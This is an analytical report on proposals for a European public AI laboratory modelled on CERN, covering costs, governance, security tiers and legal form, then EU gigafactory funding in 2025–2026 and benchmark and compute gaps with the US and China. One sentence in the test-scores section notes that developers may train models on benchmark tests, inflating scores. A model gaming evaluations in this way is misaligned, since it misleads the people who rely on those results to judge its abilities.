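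Juijn and colleagues estimated what the laboratory would need to compete with the leading companies by 2026. It would mainly need to buy 200,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, and house them on no more than five campuses.

| Item | Cost over three years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips | €13 billion | 200,000 at about €65,000 each |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | 470 megawatts at €14 million per megawatt |
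| Connections between chips | €5 billion | A percentage added to the price of the chips |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Electricity | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and administration |
| Total | €31.5 billion | |

One campus with 40,000 superchips, each containing two AI chips, could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days if each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second. This is about 70 times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. An AI Factory could spend at most €400 million on computing, enough for around 5,000 superchips.

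The budget covers only the first three years. Petropoulos and colleagues expect an AI chip to last four years on average. Replacing the chips and their connections on that schedule would cost about €4.5 billion a year. Staff, electricity and other operations would bring the cost of keeping the laboratory the same size to nearly €7 billion a year, while its competitors kept growing. A week before the blueprint appeared, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $100 billion in American data centres, though they had not yet secured the money.

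The EU, national governments and companies would share the initial cost. The laboratory could later earn money by licensing models and renting out spare computing power. Juijn and colleagues considered it unrealistic to fund it entirely from the existing EU budget. At €10.5 billion a year, the laboratory would cost about three-quarters as much as Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. They suggested joint EU borrowing, as during the pandemic, or a large private contribution.

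### Who would control it

A board of political representatives from the member countries would appoint the executive director, admit new members and make the largest decisions about scaling up and releasing models. Unlike at CERN, votes would depend partly on how much each country paid. The director would run the laboratory day to day without political approval. Petropoulos and colleagues want the board to be openly political because they think governments would otherwise try to influence an apparently neutral board behind the scenes.

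Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians. The Mission Alignment Board would audit the most important strategic decisions, publish some of its findings and advise on the first programmes. It would also draft a plan for adding new safeguards once AI reached specified levels of capability. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on whether to enlarge a programme or release a model. It would write the safety and security rules with the laboratory's directors, then audit how well staff followed them.

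Neither board could stop a release on its own. The AI Office could act against a dangerous model once the laboratory put it on the European market. But the Office is part of the Commission, which might hold a tie-breaking seat on the laboratory's political board. The Commission would then help run a developer it also regulates.

The founding members would be EU countries, their partners in the European Economic Area, and other trusted countries such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to sensitive work, while partial members would pay less and receive only the less sensitive research and services. The other members could suspend or expel a country that passed on technology without permission.

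The security rules would also have two tiers. Juijn and colleagues use a security scale from RAND, an American think tank. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 5 might stop the most important operations of the most capable states. Open research would have level 1 or 2 protection. Powerful models and sensitive projects would have level 3 or 4, which should stop criminal gangs, disloyal insiders and most routine operations by the leading cyber powers.

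Under the blueprint, the laboratory would at first publish its models, just as CERN gives away its work. Once models became too dangerous to publish, the laboratory would license their weights to approved companies. For the most dangerous models, it would keep the weights and let customers use the models only through its own servers.

### Why a Joint Undertaking

The centre commissioned The Good Lobby, a nonprofit, to write a legal comparison of CERN, Euratom, the European Research Council, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (which buys Europe's public supercomputers), the EU's research infrastructure consortia, and Imec, a Belgian chip research centre. The Good Lobby favoured a Joint Undertaking, a public partnership under Article 187 of the EU treaty through which the EU, member states and companies fund research together.

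A Joint Undertaking can take public and private money, develop commercial products, share profits among its members, admit countries outside the EU and set its own pay. Petropoulos and colleagues rejected a new treaty organisation because governments would take too long to set it up, whereas EuroHPC, a Joint Undertaking, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. They considered the European Research Council unsuitable because it cannot act as its own legal entity or do joint research with companies. The council was the closest to an EU agency in their comparison, which did not include an ordinary one such as the cybersecurity agency ENISA.

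Speed is a reasonable criterion, but a Joint Undertaking may save less time than it seems. CERN was established the year after its founders signed the Convention. They took longer to agree on what to build and where, and governments would have to settle the same questions for a Joint Undertaking. Legal freedom to hire is also not enough. EuroHPC chose to apply the EU's ordinary staff rules and had only 36 employees in 2023, partly because it could not find enough specialists.

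### An institute for science, or a plan for the whole economy

The Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors had proposed something much less ambitious in March 2024. *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* recommended a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS). It would give researchers at public universities and institutes computing power, cloud services, well-prepared datasets, access to experts from other fields, and training in how to use AI. A new funding council would pay for projects in every discipline, including the humanities.

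The advisers called this a distributed CERN for AI in research, but rejected a single flagship goal. They reasoned that a project needs one site if it depends on one physical instrument, and that a historian and a chemist who use AI need no such instrument. They also found that many scholars, including leading AI experts, barely knew how to use the facilities Europe already had. Better support would help these scholars more than a larger data centre.

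Groups that wanted a larger project objected that EDIRAS paid too little attention to a central hub, and said it should also serve industry and governments, according to SwissCore's *Idea for new EU institute on research with AI*. The objection is fair if the purpose is to build frontier models, but the Commission had asked its advisers how scientists could make better use of AI.

In July, *Towards a European Large-Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, 2024), a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, compared EDIRAS with five other proposals. CLAIRE and its partners wanted €100 billion between 2024 and 2029 for a hub and a network of research centres. euRobotics, one of those partners, argued that the EU's normal funding methods could not deliver an effort on this scale. CEPS researcher Robert Praas proposed a single European language model in three sizes for about €10 billion.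 The other three were a €10 billion fund for public digital infrastructure, a generative AI mission with no cost estimate, and Renda's own 2019 idea of a mission covering all information technology.

Andrea Renda thought these proposals were compatible and combined them into one programme. Its goal was to secure trustworthy AI for European science, industry and public services by 2035. It would cost €100 billion to €120 billion over seven years, and national governments and foundations would pay part of this. Renda left the legal form open, suggesting a Joint Undertaking, a mission or a new kind of body. He wanted research groups throughout Europe to test different approaches under central management.

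| | Centre for Future Generations | Group of Chief Scientific Advisors | Renda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Build trustworthy general-purpose models | Help scientists use AI | Develop and spread trustworthy AI across the economy |
| Structure | Central research hub, up to five computing campuses, outside programmes | Network of sites | Central management, many sites |
| Cost | €30–35 billion over three years | No figure | €100–120 billion over seven years |
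| Average cost per year | About €11 billion | No figure | About €16 billion |

Renda's plan would cost more each year than the centre's but might include less frontier research, since it also covers applications, skills and digital infrastructure. Such a broad programme is easier to approve because it offers something to every government, although its breadth also makes it harder to judge. Renda acknowledged this difficulty, writing that none of the existing proposals had a clear objective, justification, structure or timetable. His paper asks, but does not answer, whether a large initiative would do more good than the alternatives, including leaving AI to the market.

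### Money, energy and people

Europe has plenty of money, but little of it goes into AI companies. Juijn and colleagues put Europeans' idle savings at a third of the size of the American economy. Yet Renda reports that private AI investment in 2023 was about €5.5 billion in the EU, compared with €62.5 billion in the United States. When the French developer Mistral raised about €600 million in 2024, much of the money came from North America. The centre's laboratory would add almost twice the EU's 2023 total each year, but American investors would still be spending six times as much as the laboratory.

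This suggests reforming capital markets so that pension funds and other investors can more easily back young European companies. The Centre for Future Generations later put a single EU capital market first in a list of urgent measures. It also recommended special zones where companies could quickly get permits for data centres, which would attract private investment without much public spending.

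Petropoulos and colleagues reply that Europe needs both market reform and public projects, because a public laboratory can bring researchers together and take risks that investors avoid. Juijn and colleagues add that one visible success might persuade Europeans to invest at home. The reply is convincing for research into safer kinds of AI, which may take years to earn money, but less so for commercial models. A start-up using the laboratory's models would still face different languages and national rules across Europe, which the centre considers a major reason European technology companies stay small.

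Electricity makes up only about 5 percent of the laboratory's budget, so doubling the bill would raise the total from €31.5 billion to €33 billion. Connecting 470 megawatts of reliable power in time would be much harder than paying for it, and money alone would not shorten the wait for permits and grid connections. The laboratory could rent computing power from foreign companies in the meantime, but it would then depend on the suppliers it was meant to replace.

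Hiring may be the hardest problem. Juijn and colleagues report that Europe produces 12 percent of the best AI undergraduates, compared with 18 percent for the United States, and that only 71 percent of AI researchers who attend graduate school in Europe go on to work there. The budget's €500,000 per employee is generous by public standards, but companies such as Google DeepMind have offered their best researchers millions of dollars in shares, which a public laboratory cannot match.

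Supporters believe that access to computing power would attract people whom pay alone would not. Many academics moved to companies because universities could not afford to test their ideas on large models. Reddel and Pataki point out in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that Britain and the United States attracted experts to their AI safety institutes by first hiring well-known researchers. The same approach would probably work for recruiting a few dozen people, but nobody has shown that a European public body could recruit 3,000.

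### CERN's model and a commercial technology

Unlike CERN, an AI laboratory would compete with companies for chips, staff and customers. It would also need new chips every four years, whereas a collider can produce new science for decades.

The laboratory's two main aims, original research and commercial success, also conflict. Juijn and colleagues want it to pursue approaches that companies neglect, but Reddel and Pataki write that it could give the EU a "multi-trillion euro market share". Customers will not choose a model just because its design is original. If the laboratory had to earn money to repay loans, its directors would have a strong reason to copy products that already sell well. The minimum share for basic research would protect only a quarter of the budget.

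The free-rider problem makes this harder. If the laboratory published its models, countries that had paid nothing could use them too. If it sold access, the paying countries could recover some of their money, but European start-ups would have to pay for models that their taxes had funded. Under the centre's plan, the laboratory would shift from publishing its models to licensing them as they became more dangerous. Members would therefore have little to sell until the laboratory had built a model powerful enough to keep secret.

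Security is another difference. A laboratory set up to match American and Chinese developers would interest foreign intelligence services from the start, and level 4 protection would not reliably stop a priority operation by a leading cyber power. Juijn and colleagues accept that the laboratory might later need level 5, and they would also limit who could see sensitive work. But each additional government with full access would give spies another place to look for that work.

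Supporters' strongest reply is that a public laboratory would be easier to trust than a private company. Private companies answer to their shareholders, and in 2024 the leading developers were disclosing less about their models. A public laboratory could publish its safety tests and let outsiders check them, which might persuade hospitals and ministries to use its models. On this view, that openness would be worth paying for even if the models were somewhat less capable than the best American ones.

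But a laboratory with that more modest aim would not need to match the largest companies, so the case for spending €31.5 billion would be weaker. Juijn and colleagues argue that a small laboratory would be a waste of money, because most customers choose only the best model. They illustrate this with a graph in which the return stays negative until the investment is large, but the numbers are invented.

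In their 2025 blueprint, Petropoulos and colleagues cite the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with relatively few resources, as evidence that newcomers could still catch up. DeepSeek's success also casts doubt on the first premise of the coordination argument, that no single European country or company can reach the frontier alone. If a company can get there with modest resources, one of them might too.

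DeepSeek publishes its model weights, which also weakens the conclusion that Europe must either pool its resources or depend on others. European companies can run a published model on their own computers, where its developer cannot switch it off. If published models kept up with the best private ones, Juijn and colleagues would have the laboratory build on the published models and train fewer of its own. Europe would still depend on foreign developers to keep publishing new versions. The risk of losing access was real, since Apple and Meta withheld some new AI products from the EU in 2024. Other critics object that one more frontier laboratory would make the race with the United States and China more dangerous, even if it helped Europe.

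### All 27 states, or a few

In the five-state example, four countries that agree on one site pay 30 for a benefit of 40, so they gain 10. If all five take part but can agree only on building in every country, they gain 5. A smaller group can therefore do better, even though one country contributes nothing. It can also decide faster and share secrets with fewer people.

Europe's AI industry is already concentrated enough for a shared laboratory to work. Renda names London, Munich, Paris and Eindhoven as the main centres of research and investment, so Britain, Germany, France and the Netherlands could found a laboratory that drew on all four cities. If they split its budget equally, each country would pay about €2.6 billion a year. That is a lot for a research project, especially for the Netherlands, but all four governments could afford it.

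The founders would find it harder to use the EU budget without the other states, because all 27 countries pay into it. A Joint Undertaking would also need the approval of the Council of Ministers, where excluded governments could vote against it. Smaller countries would have good reason to complain if their researchers left for a laboratory they had no say in.

Petropoulos and colleagues would keep the sensitive work at a central site and give more countries a share of the money through other research programmes and several computing campuses. Juijn and colleagues also suggest shares in the laboratory, with terms that favour smaller countries. Spreading the benefits this way is politically sensible, but it recreates some of the pressure to spread money around that the laboratory was supposed to overcome. Its success would depend on governments accepting that another country would get the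 central site, along with the best-known researchers and the largest models.

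## 2025 and 2026: what the EU has funded and built

The Commission decided to support many separate computing centres instead of one laboratory, so European governments have not had to agree on a central site. Ursula von der Leyen announced the programme, InvestAI, at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. It would add €50 billion of public money to the €150 billion that private investors had pledged the day before, for a total of €200 billion over five years. The public share included a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", according to Science|Business' *EU to invest €50B to ‘supercharge’ innovation in artificial intelligence* (2025). These data centres would each hold around 100,000 advanced chips and specialise in training very large models.

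Von der Leyen presented the gigafactories as fulfilling her 2024 promise of something like CERN. She said CERN lets the best minds in the world work together, and "we want the same to happen in our AI gigafactories". Bálint Pataki, who helped design the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory, thought the gigafactories were the right way to do this, because research on trustworthy AI would need that much computing power. He did not want Europe to use them to remake ChatGPT.

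InvestAI's €200 billion combines €50 billion from the EU with €150 billion from private investors, who decide where their own share goes. The investors said they would back AI companies, businesses that apply AI, energy and data centres. The EU's first contributions would come from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. A spokesperson for the trade association DigitalEurope complained that none of the €50 billion was "fresh".

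### The action plan and the AI Factories

In April 2025 the Commission published the AI Continent Action Plan, which covers infrastructure, data, skills, algorithms and simpler rules. The plan is a policy paper, so its money comes from other programmes. It includes the gigafactories, a future Cloud and AI Development Act, and the AI Factories, which researchers can already use. An AI Factory combines a public supercomputer with staff who help start-ups, small companies and scientists use it for AI.

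The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys Europe's public supercomputers, runs the AI Factories programme. It has 19 AI Factories in 16 countries and 13 smaller "antennas", for a total investment of €2.6 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). But von der Leyen spoke of €10 billion for the AI Factories, and a think tank later put the initiative at €8 billion. EuroHPC's entire budget includes about €4.1 billion from the EU, which national governments match, so these larger figures probably include supercomputers that Europe would have bought anyway.

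JUPITER, in Germany, is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, and France will get a second machine of the same class, Alice Recoque, in 2027 (EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026)). But many scientific users share these machines, so an AI developer can rarely expect exclusive use of one for months at a time.

The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), the think tank that gave the €8 billion figure, welcomed the action plan but thought it did too little to address Europe's shortages of computing power and energy. ECFR's *Back to the future* (2025) recommends creating special zones where data centres could get permits faster, and reserving a substantial part of the factories and gigafactories for open-source models, which European companies could adapt cheaply. It notes that authorities in Dublin had halted new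 data centres until 2028. ECFR was also concerned about chips, because American rules at the time limited how many most EU countries could import, and President Trump could have tightened them further. It wanted subsidies for European chip factories and suggested using Europe's lead in chip-making machines as leverage in negotiations.

The Commission has since acted to secure chips, mostly from American companies. After a trade deal with the United States, it signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to give the gigafactories access to hardware. This makes a shortage less likely but leaves Europe just as dependent on American suppliers.

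### How a gigafactory is financed

On 20 January 2026, an amended regulation gave EuroHPC the wider mandate it needed to fund gigafactories. EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven centres on 30 July. By then, eighteen member states had agreed to buy computing time jointly, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). The Netherlands, where ASML is based, was not among them.

A gigafactory would be a private business with governments as guaranteed customers. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the regulation also allowed governments to pay part of the construction cost upfront, but the tender uses only advance promises to buy. The money would move as follows:

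1. A consortium of companies and investors raises the money, buys the chips and builds the centre.
2. The EU promises to buy computing time worth up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment. The host country promises at least as much.
3. Once the centre is running, the public buyers pay every quarter for the time they have received. They can pass this time on to researchers and companies, or resell it.
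4. The consortium sells the remaining time to other customers.

The equipment includes chips, storage, networks and rack cooling, but not the building or the site's general utilities. The public share of the whole project is therefore smaller than the "one third" that officials often mention. If a gigafactory needed €2.9 billion of equipment and €1.5 billion for everything else, the EU and the host country would each buy about €500 million of computing time. Public money would then cover 23 percent of the €4.4 billion total. Investors would have to raise the full €4.4 billion before receiving any public payment, then earn back the rest from other customers, who would have no obligation to buy computing time.

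EuroHPC has divided the seven projects into two sizes. The chip numbers below come from its preliminary presentation in June 2026.

| | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gigafactories | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| Further EU money, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
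| Money from host countries | At least the same | At least the same |

For all seven projects, the EU would pay €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. National governments would match that €5 billion, and the Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. Only the EU's first €1 billion, about 3 percent of the €30 billion total, is secure. The €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which governments have yet to agree. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) made the same point when the call opened.

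### What the chips could do

The chip numbers are also less impressive than they look, because EuroHPC counts in equivalents of the H100, a chip that NVIDIA launched in 2022. A consortium that bought chips 2.5 times as fast would need only 40,000 to meet the 100,000 minimum. Counting this way is sensible for comparing different products, but von der Leyen had promised 100,000 "cutting-edge" chips per site, which would provide considerably more computing power by the time the gigafactories open.

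If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a large gigafactory at full size could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, 35 times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. That would be a large training run, but about half of what one campus of the Centre for Future Generations' proposed laboratory could do in the same time. A commercial operator would also be unlikely to give every chip to one customer for 100 days, because it must also supply the public buyers and others.

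If each chip needed 1.7 kilowatts, as in Meta's Llama 3 data centre, 100,000 H100s would need about 170 megawatts. Newer chips would probably need less for the same work. To qualify, a consortium needs only to have built and operated a 5-megawatt AI data centre in the last three years. EuroHPC could hardly have required much more without excluding most European companies, but some winners may have to build a data centre many times larger than any they have run before.

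### Who chooses the sites, and when

Independent experts and a financial institution will score the bids, and EuroHPC's Governing Board will choose the winners. The board includes the Commission, 38 participating states and three private members. But under EuroHPC's guidance, national governments should have no role in evaluating or selecting bids, and should not discuss future bids with particular consortia. Each government says beforehand how much it will pay for a gigafactory on its territory, and owes nothing if no winning site is there.

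After the award, a public body with one member from the Commission and one from each national buyer will oversee each gigafactory. It must approve major changes in ownership or purpose, and access agreements with foreign users that might threaten EU security. The body has no research programme to direct, and the consortium decides which customers to seek.

By 5 December 2026 EuroHPC had not chosen any gigafactory sites. Bids were originally due on 12 November, but in October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Consortia often submit at the last moment, so the lack of bids three weeks before a deadline proves little. The second delay is more significant, because it was meant to give governments time to finish their budget procedures and commit their money. On 5 November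 EuroHPC extended the deadline for the four medium gigafactories to 4 February 2027 (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). Bidding for the three large ones closed on 3 December.

Several places have prepared bids. Portugal is backing the port of Sines with up to €200 million for computing time, which EuroHPC would match. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that German investors are interested but worry about bureaucracy. The Catalan government has approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of industrial land for a gigafactory at Móra la Nova, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d'IA* (2026). France plans to contribute €100 million (Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*),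 which is the most the EU would contribute to the first phase of one medium project.

The Commission wants the gigafactories to be running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The medium ones will probably miss that date. EuroHPC allows about seven weeks to evaluate bids and up to 18 months to build after the contract is signed, so a site bid for in February 2027 would open in autumn 2028. The second phase could take another year, if the EU budget provides the money and the consortium has found enough customers.

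### Who would use them

The tender protects European control by requiring that an EU-controlled company or other body lead the consortium and that data stay in the EU under EU law. However, consortia that use American chips must also comply with American restrictions on their use, even if the gigafactory has no foreign owners.

Open Future points out that the tender allows large American cloud companies to become anchor customers, whose long contracts would help a gigafactory raise money. The services these companies sell from the gigafactory may fall outside its sovereignty conditions. The first large customers could therefore be the companies that the programme is supposed to make Europe less dependent on, although bidders have to show how they would widen their customer base over time.

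The Commission accepts this because it cannot be sure of enough European demand. This is a reasonable way to keep a data centre solvent, but public buyers would hold only a minority of the computing time. Open Future also doubts that European companies and researchers will need centres of this type and size. If they mostly adapt existing models, many smaller centres might serve them better.

### The Apply AI Strategy and the institute for science

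The European Commission's next programme, the *Apply AI Strategy* (October 2025), focuses on the use of AI. It starts from the fact that only 13.5 percent of EU businesses use the technology. It offers around €1 billion, which the Commission allocates through existing programmes such as Horizon Europe, Digital Europe and EU4Health. The money is for projects including AI-supported screening centres for cancer and heart disease, faster adoption of robots, and manufacturing models that companies would train on pooled data.

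The strategy also includes a Frontier AI Initiative, meant to bring together Europe's leading AI companies and researchers, and a grand challenge, a competition to build open frontier models on public supercomputers. These come closest to the original purpose of a CERN for AI because they focus on making models. But they must share the strategy's €1 billion with hospitals, factories and many other users. A competition can also help a good team train one model without funding the next.

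The strategy also promises highly secure computing facilities for training defence and space models. CERN's Convention would forbid such work, so a European AI laboratory that copied this rule would have to leave it to others, while the gigafactories can take it on under stricter security.

A companion strategy created the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a virtual institute that supports the use of AI across scientific disciplines. Scientists stay at their own universities and compete for Horizon Europe grants. The Commission's scientific advisers had recommended a similarly distributed institute in 2024.

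### The Cloud and AI Development Act

In 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act as part of a package on technological sovereignty. The Act is meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, Europe depends on foreign countries for over 80 percent of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property.

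The proposal needs approval from Parliament and national governments. It may eventually matter more than the gigafactory money, because getting land, permits and power delays new data centres even when investors are willing to pay. ECFR criticised the action plan mainly for not removing such obstacles.

More data centres might not give European developers more computing power. The Commission's impact assessment, which Open Future discusses, found that operators often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because contracts with these companies repay the investment sooner. Tripling capacity could therefore bring more American cloud services to Europe. That would still make those services faster and put the buildings under European law.

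### New money and relabelled money

| Programme | Public money promised | Committed by December 2026 | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvestAI | €50 billion | No separate total, since it draws on other programmes | Commission and governments | Gigafactory bidding under way |
| AI Factories | €2.6 billion, including national money | Programme funded | EuroHPC's Governing Board | 19 selected |
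| Gigafactories, first phase | €2 billion, half from the EU | €1 billion from the EU, national money partly unsettled | EuroHPC's Governing Board | No sites chosen |
| Gigafactories, second phase | €8 billion, half from the EU | None | Governments and Parliament, through the next EU budget | Waiting for the budget |
| Apply AI Strategy | About €1 billion | Comes from existing programmes | Commission | Programme under way |
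| RAISE | Horizon Europe grants | Varies by call | Commission | Virtual institute |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Mainly a change in the law | Not applicable | Parliament and governments | Proposal |

Adding up these amounts would count some money twice, because InvestAI includes some of the others. Nearly all the EU money that is certain today comes from the 2021–2027 budget, which governments agreed before any of these programmes existed. The Commission has moved it to AI from other uses, or kept it in AI under a new name. Moving money can still be worthwhile, because shifting it from a less useful digital project to a supercomputer increases AI funding even if the EU budget stays the same. Pataki accepted that InvestAI would involve trade-offs and sacrifices, but argued that programmes such as Digital Europe, which would lose funding to it, could ultimately benefit.

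Contributions to the gigafactories from national budgets are closer to new money, though governments may also use EU funds they already receive. The private investment is also closer to new money if it would not have gone to European data centres anyway. That is hard to establish, because companies were building data centres in Europe before InvestAI and will want public customers for projects they had already planned.

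The €30 billion total for the gigafactories is almost what the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would have cost. The laboratory's money would have funded one research organisation with its own staff. The gigafactory money pays for data centres, and seven sets of investors expect a return on most of it.

### Why the Commission chose many sites

The Commission's main reason for spreading out the centres is to widen access to computing power. Von der Leyen said she wanted AI developers to compete on how innovative they are, "not just on their access to chips". On this view, computing power is the scarce resource, and a start-up in Lisbon or a university in Warsaw gains more from being able to buy it than from a laboratory that employs other people. European companies' low use of AI is another argument for a programme that serves many customers.

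Cost is another reason. The tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" because each gigafactory needs at least €4 billion to €5 billion. Governments will pay only a fraction of this, so they need companies to invest, and companies prefer to choose their own sites and partners. EuroHPC adds that smaller linked sites can provide backup and share the workload when one centre is busy.

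These are good reasons for a computing service but weaker ones for a frontier laboratory. A start-up without a centre nearby can rent chips in another country over the internet, and splitting one large training run between countries slows it down. The funding rules also spread the centres out, because each government's money goes to a site on its own territory. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the seven centres are expected to be in at least seven member states. The Commission has avoided the quarrel over a single site by giving more countries a chance to host a centre.

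### Which parts of a joint laboratory exist

Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE (formerly the CLAIRE network), reject the comparison with CERN altogether. They accuse the Commission of playing with words by attaching the name of a popular idea to something else. They describe the gigafactories as a series of supercomputers and the science programme as largely a bundle of Horizon Europe calls. Their network has campaigned for its own version of a CERN for AI since 2018, but their argument rests on features of CERN that anyone can check.

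They attribute CERN's success to six features. An international treaty gives it legitimacy and stable finances. It takes only public money and is independent of companies, single governments and bodies such as the Commission. Every member state sends both a scientific and a political delegate to its governing body. Its funding is large and lasts for decades. Its people and machines are concentrated in one place. Scientists from all the member states work there for a time and then take home what they have learned.

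The gigafactories have almost none of these features. They are based on an EU regulation and on purchasing contracts that last six and a half years. Private investors supply most of the money, and companies run the facilities. The sites will be deliberately spread out. Users throughout Europe will be able to get computing time, which partly meets the last condition, but renting chips from the same supplier does not mean that they will work together.

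Hoos and Irgens set a standard that other proposals for a CERN for AI would also fail. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, wanted company funding, and a Joint Undertaking instead of a treaty. Nobody has shown that an AI laboratory needs all six features in Hoos and Irgens's standard, and public money alone might not pay for new chips every four years. Their complaint is more convincing where the two designs agree. Both would bring researchers together at a central site to work on a common programme with reliable funding.

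The EU now has public supercomputers that scientists and small companies can use, a legal body that buys computing power for many governments at once, and grants for scientists who work with AI. It has no central research site for AI, no permanent staff to build frontier models, and no long-term programme for deciding which models to build and who may use them. A researcher with a promising new design can apply for time on JUPITER, but she would have to find the team, the salaries and most of the chips herself to turn the design into a frontier model.

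## 2026: how far Europe is behind the United States and China

Europe's best AI model in late 2026 is Mistral Large 4, which the French company previewed on 6 October and published in full at the end of the month. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that it ranks first among models from outside the United States and China. Four Chinese companies (Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek) have open models that score higher. Europe also ranks third on most other indicators, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what is counted.

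| Indicator | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, version 5 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | About 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 26 (Mistral Large 4) |
| Time behind the best American models | – | 7 months on average since 2023 | 6 to 12 months in late 2025 |
| Notable models in 2025 | 59 | 35 | 2, including Britain |
| Share of the world's AI computing capacity | About 75% | Under 20% | About 5% |

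### Test scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of many tests into one index. The preview of Mistral's Large 4 scored 38 on version 4.3.2 of the index, ranking 64th of 225 models, according to *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026) from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. On 27 October Artificial Analysis switched to version 5, in which 60 percent of the tests are private or have secret answers. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) reports that Large 4 fell to 25, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58.

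The gap between them grew from 20 points to 33 overnight, although neither model had changed. Developers can train a model for a test they have seen, on purpose or by accident, so the older version of the test probably overstated the ability of some models that now score lower. Large 4 was one of twelve models with published or promised weights that lost 12 to 16 points. The finished model, which had three more weeks of training than the preview, scores 26 (Maier, 2026, in *Le Chonk on the Scales*).

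Chinese models lost ground too. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3 within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On version 5 of the index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is 12 points behind the best American model, which would put it at about 46. Moonshot has not published that model's weights, and the best model with published weights is 26 points behind. The models a European company can run on its own computers are therefore much weaker than those it can rent.

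Epoch AI, a research organisation, also merges many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to express the gap in months. Since 2023 every model at the top of the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models from any country have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Large 4 is not among the best open-weight models, so its lag is presumably longer. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) put European models six to 12 months behind American and Chinese ones in late 2025, and Large 4's scores give little reason to think that Europe has caught up since.

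If progress speeds up, a company that stays six months behind the best model will fall further behind it in ability. The four-month lag on Epoch's index corresponded to eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both indices leave out models that companies use internally but have not released.

A model may be better at some tasks than its overall score suggests. Maier reports that Large 4 scores 48 percent on Artificial Analysis' test of coding agents, about the same as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, while using 47 percent fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). A company that pays by the token may care more about that saving than about a few points on the main index.

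### Counting notable models

The count of notable models comes from a blueprint by Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, as reported in *欧盟工业AI蓝图* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The count depends on a judgement of which models are notable, and it weights specialised and frontier models equally.

The count also depends on how the counters assign nationality. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so they must have treated its models as American to count only two for Europe and Britain together. The figure therefore understates how much frontier research happens in Europe. It better reflects who controls that research, because DeepMind's American parent company decides what happens to the results.

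### Computing power

The gap is widest in computing power. Negele and colleagues measure capacity in operations per second, which is better than counting data centres because new chips are far faster than old ones. But they measure capacity by location, and many of the chips in Europe serve American cloud companies, so European companies control less than 5 percent of the world's capacity, although they can also rent chips abroad.

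Mistral trained Large 4 in its own European data centres on 3,800 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips, and the training took about two months. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total was:

3,800 × 10¹⁵ × 60 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

That is twice the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, and about as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Large 4 is still a far better model, because training methods have improved. Negele and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, they would become about 47 times as efficient over three and a half years.

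American developers also benefited from better methods, but they kept buying chips as well. According to Negele and colleagues, the compute used in leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Mistral therefore seems to be short of chips more than ideas. That supports the EU's decision to spend on data centres, provided companies like Mistral can afford to use them.

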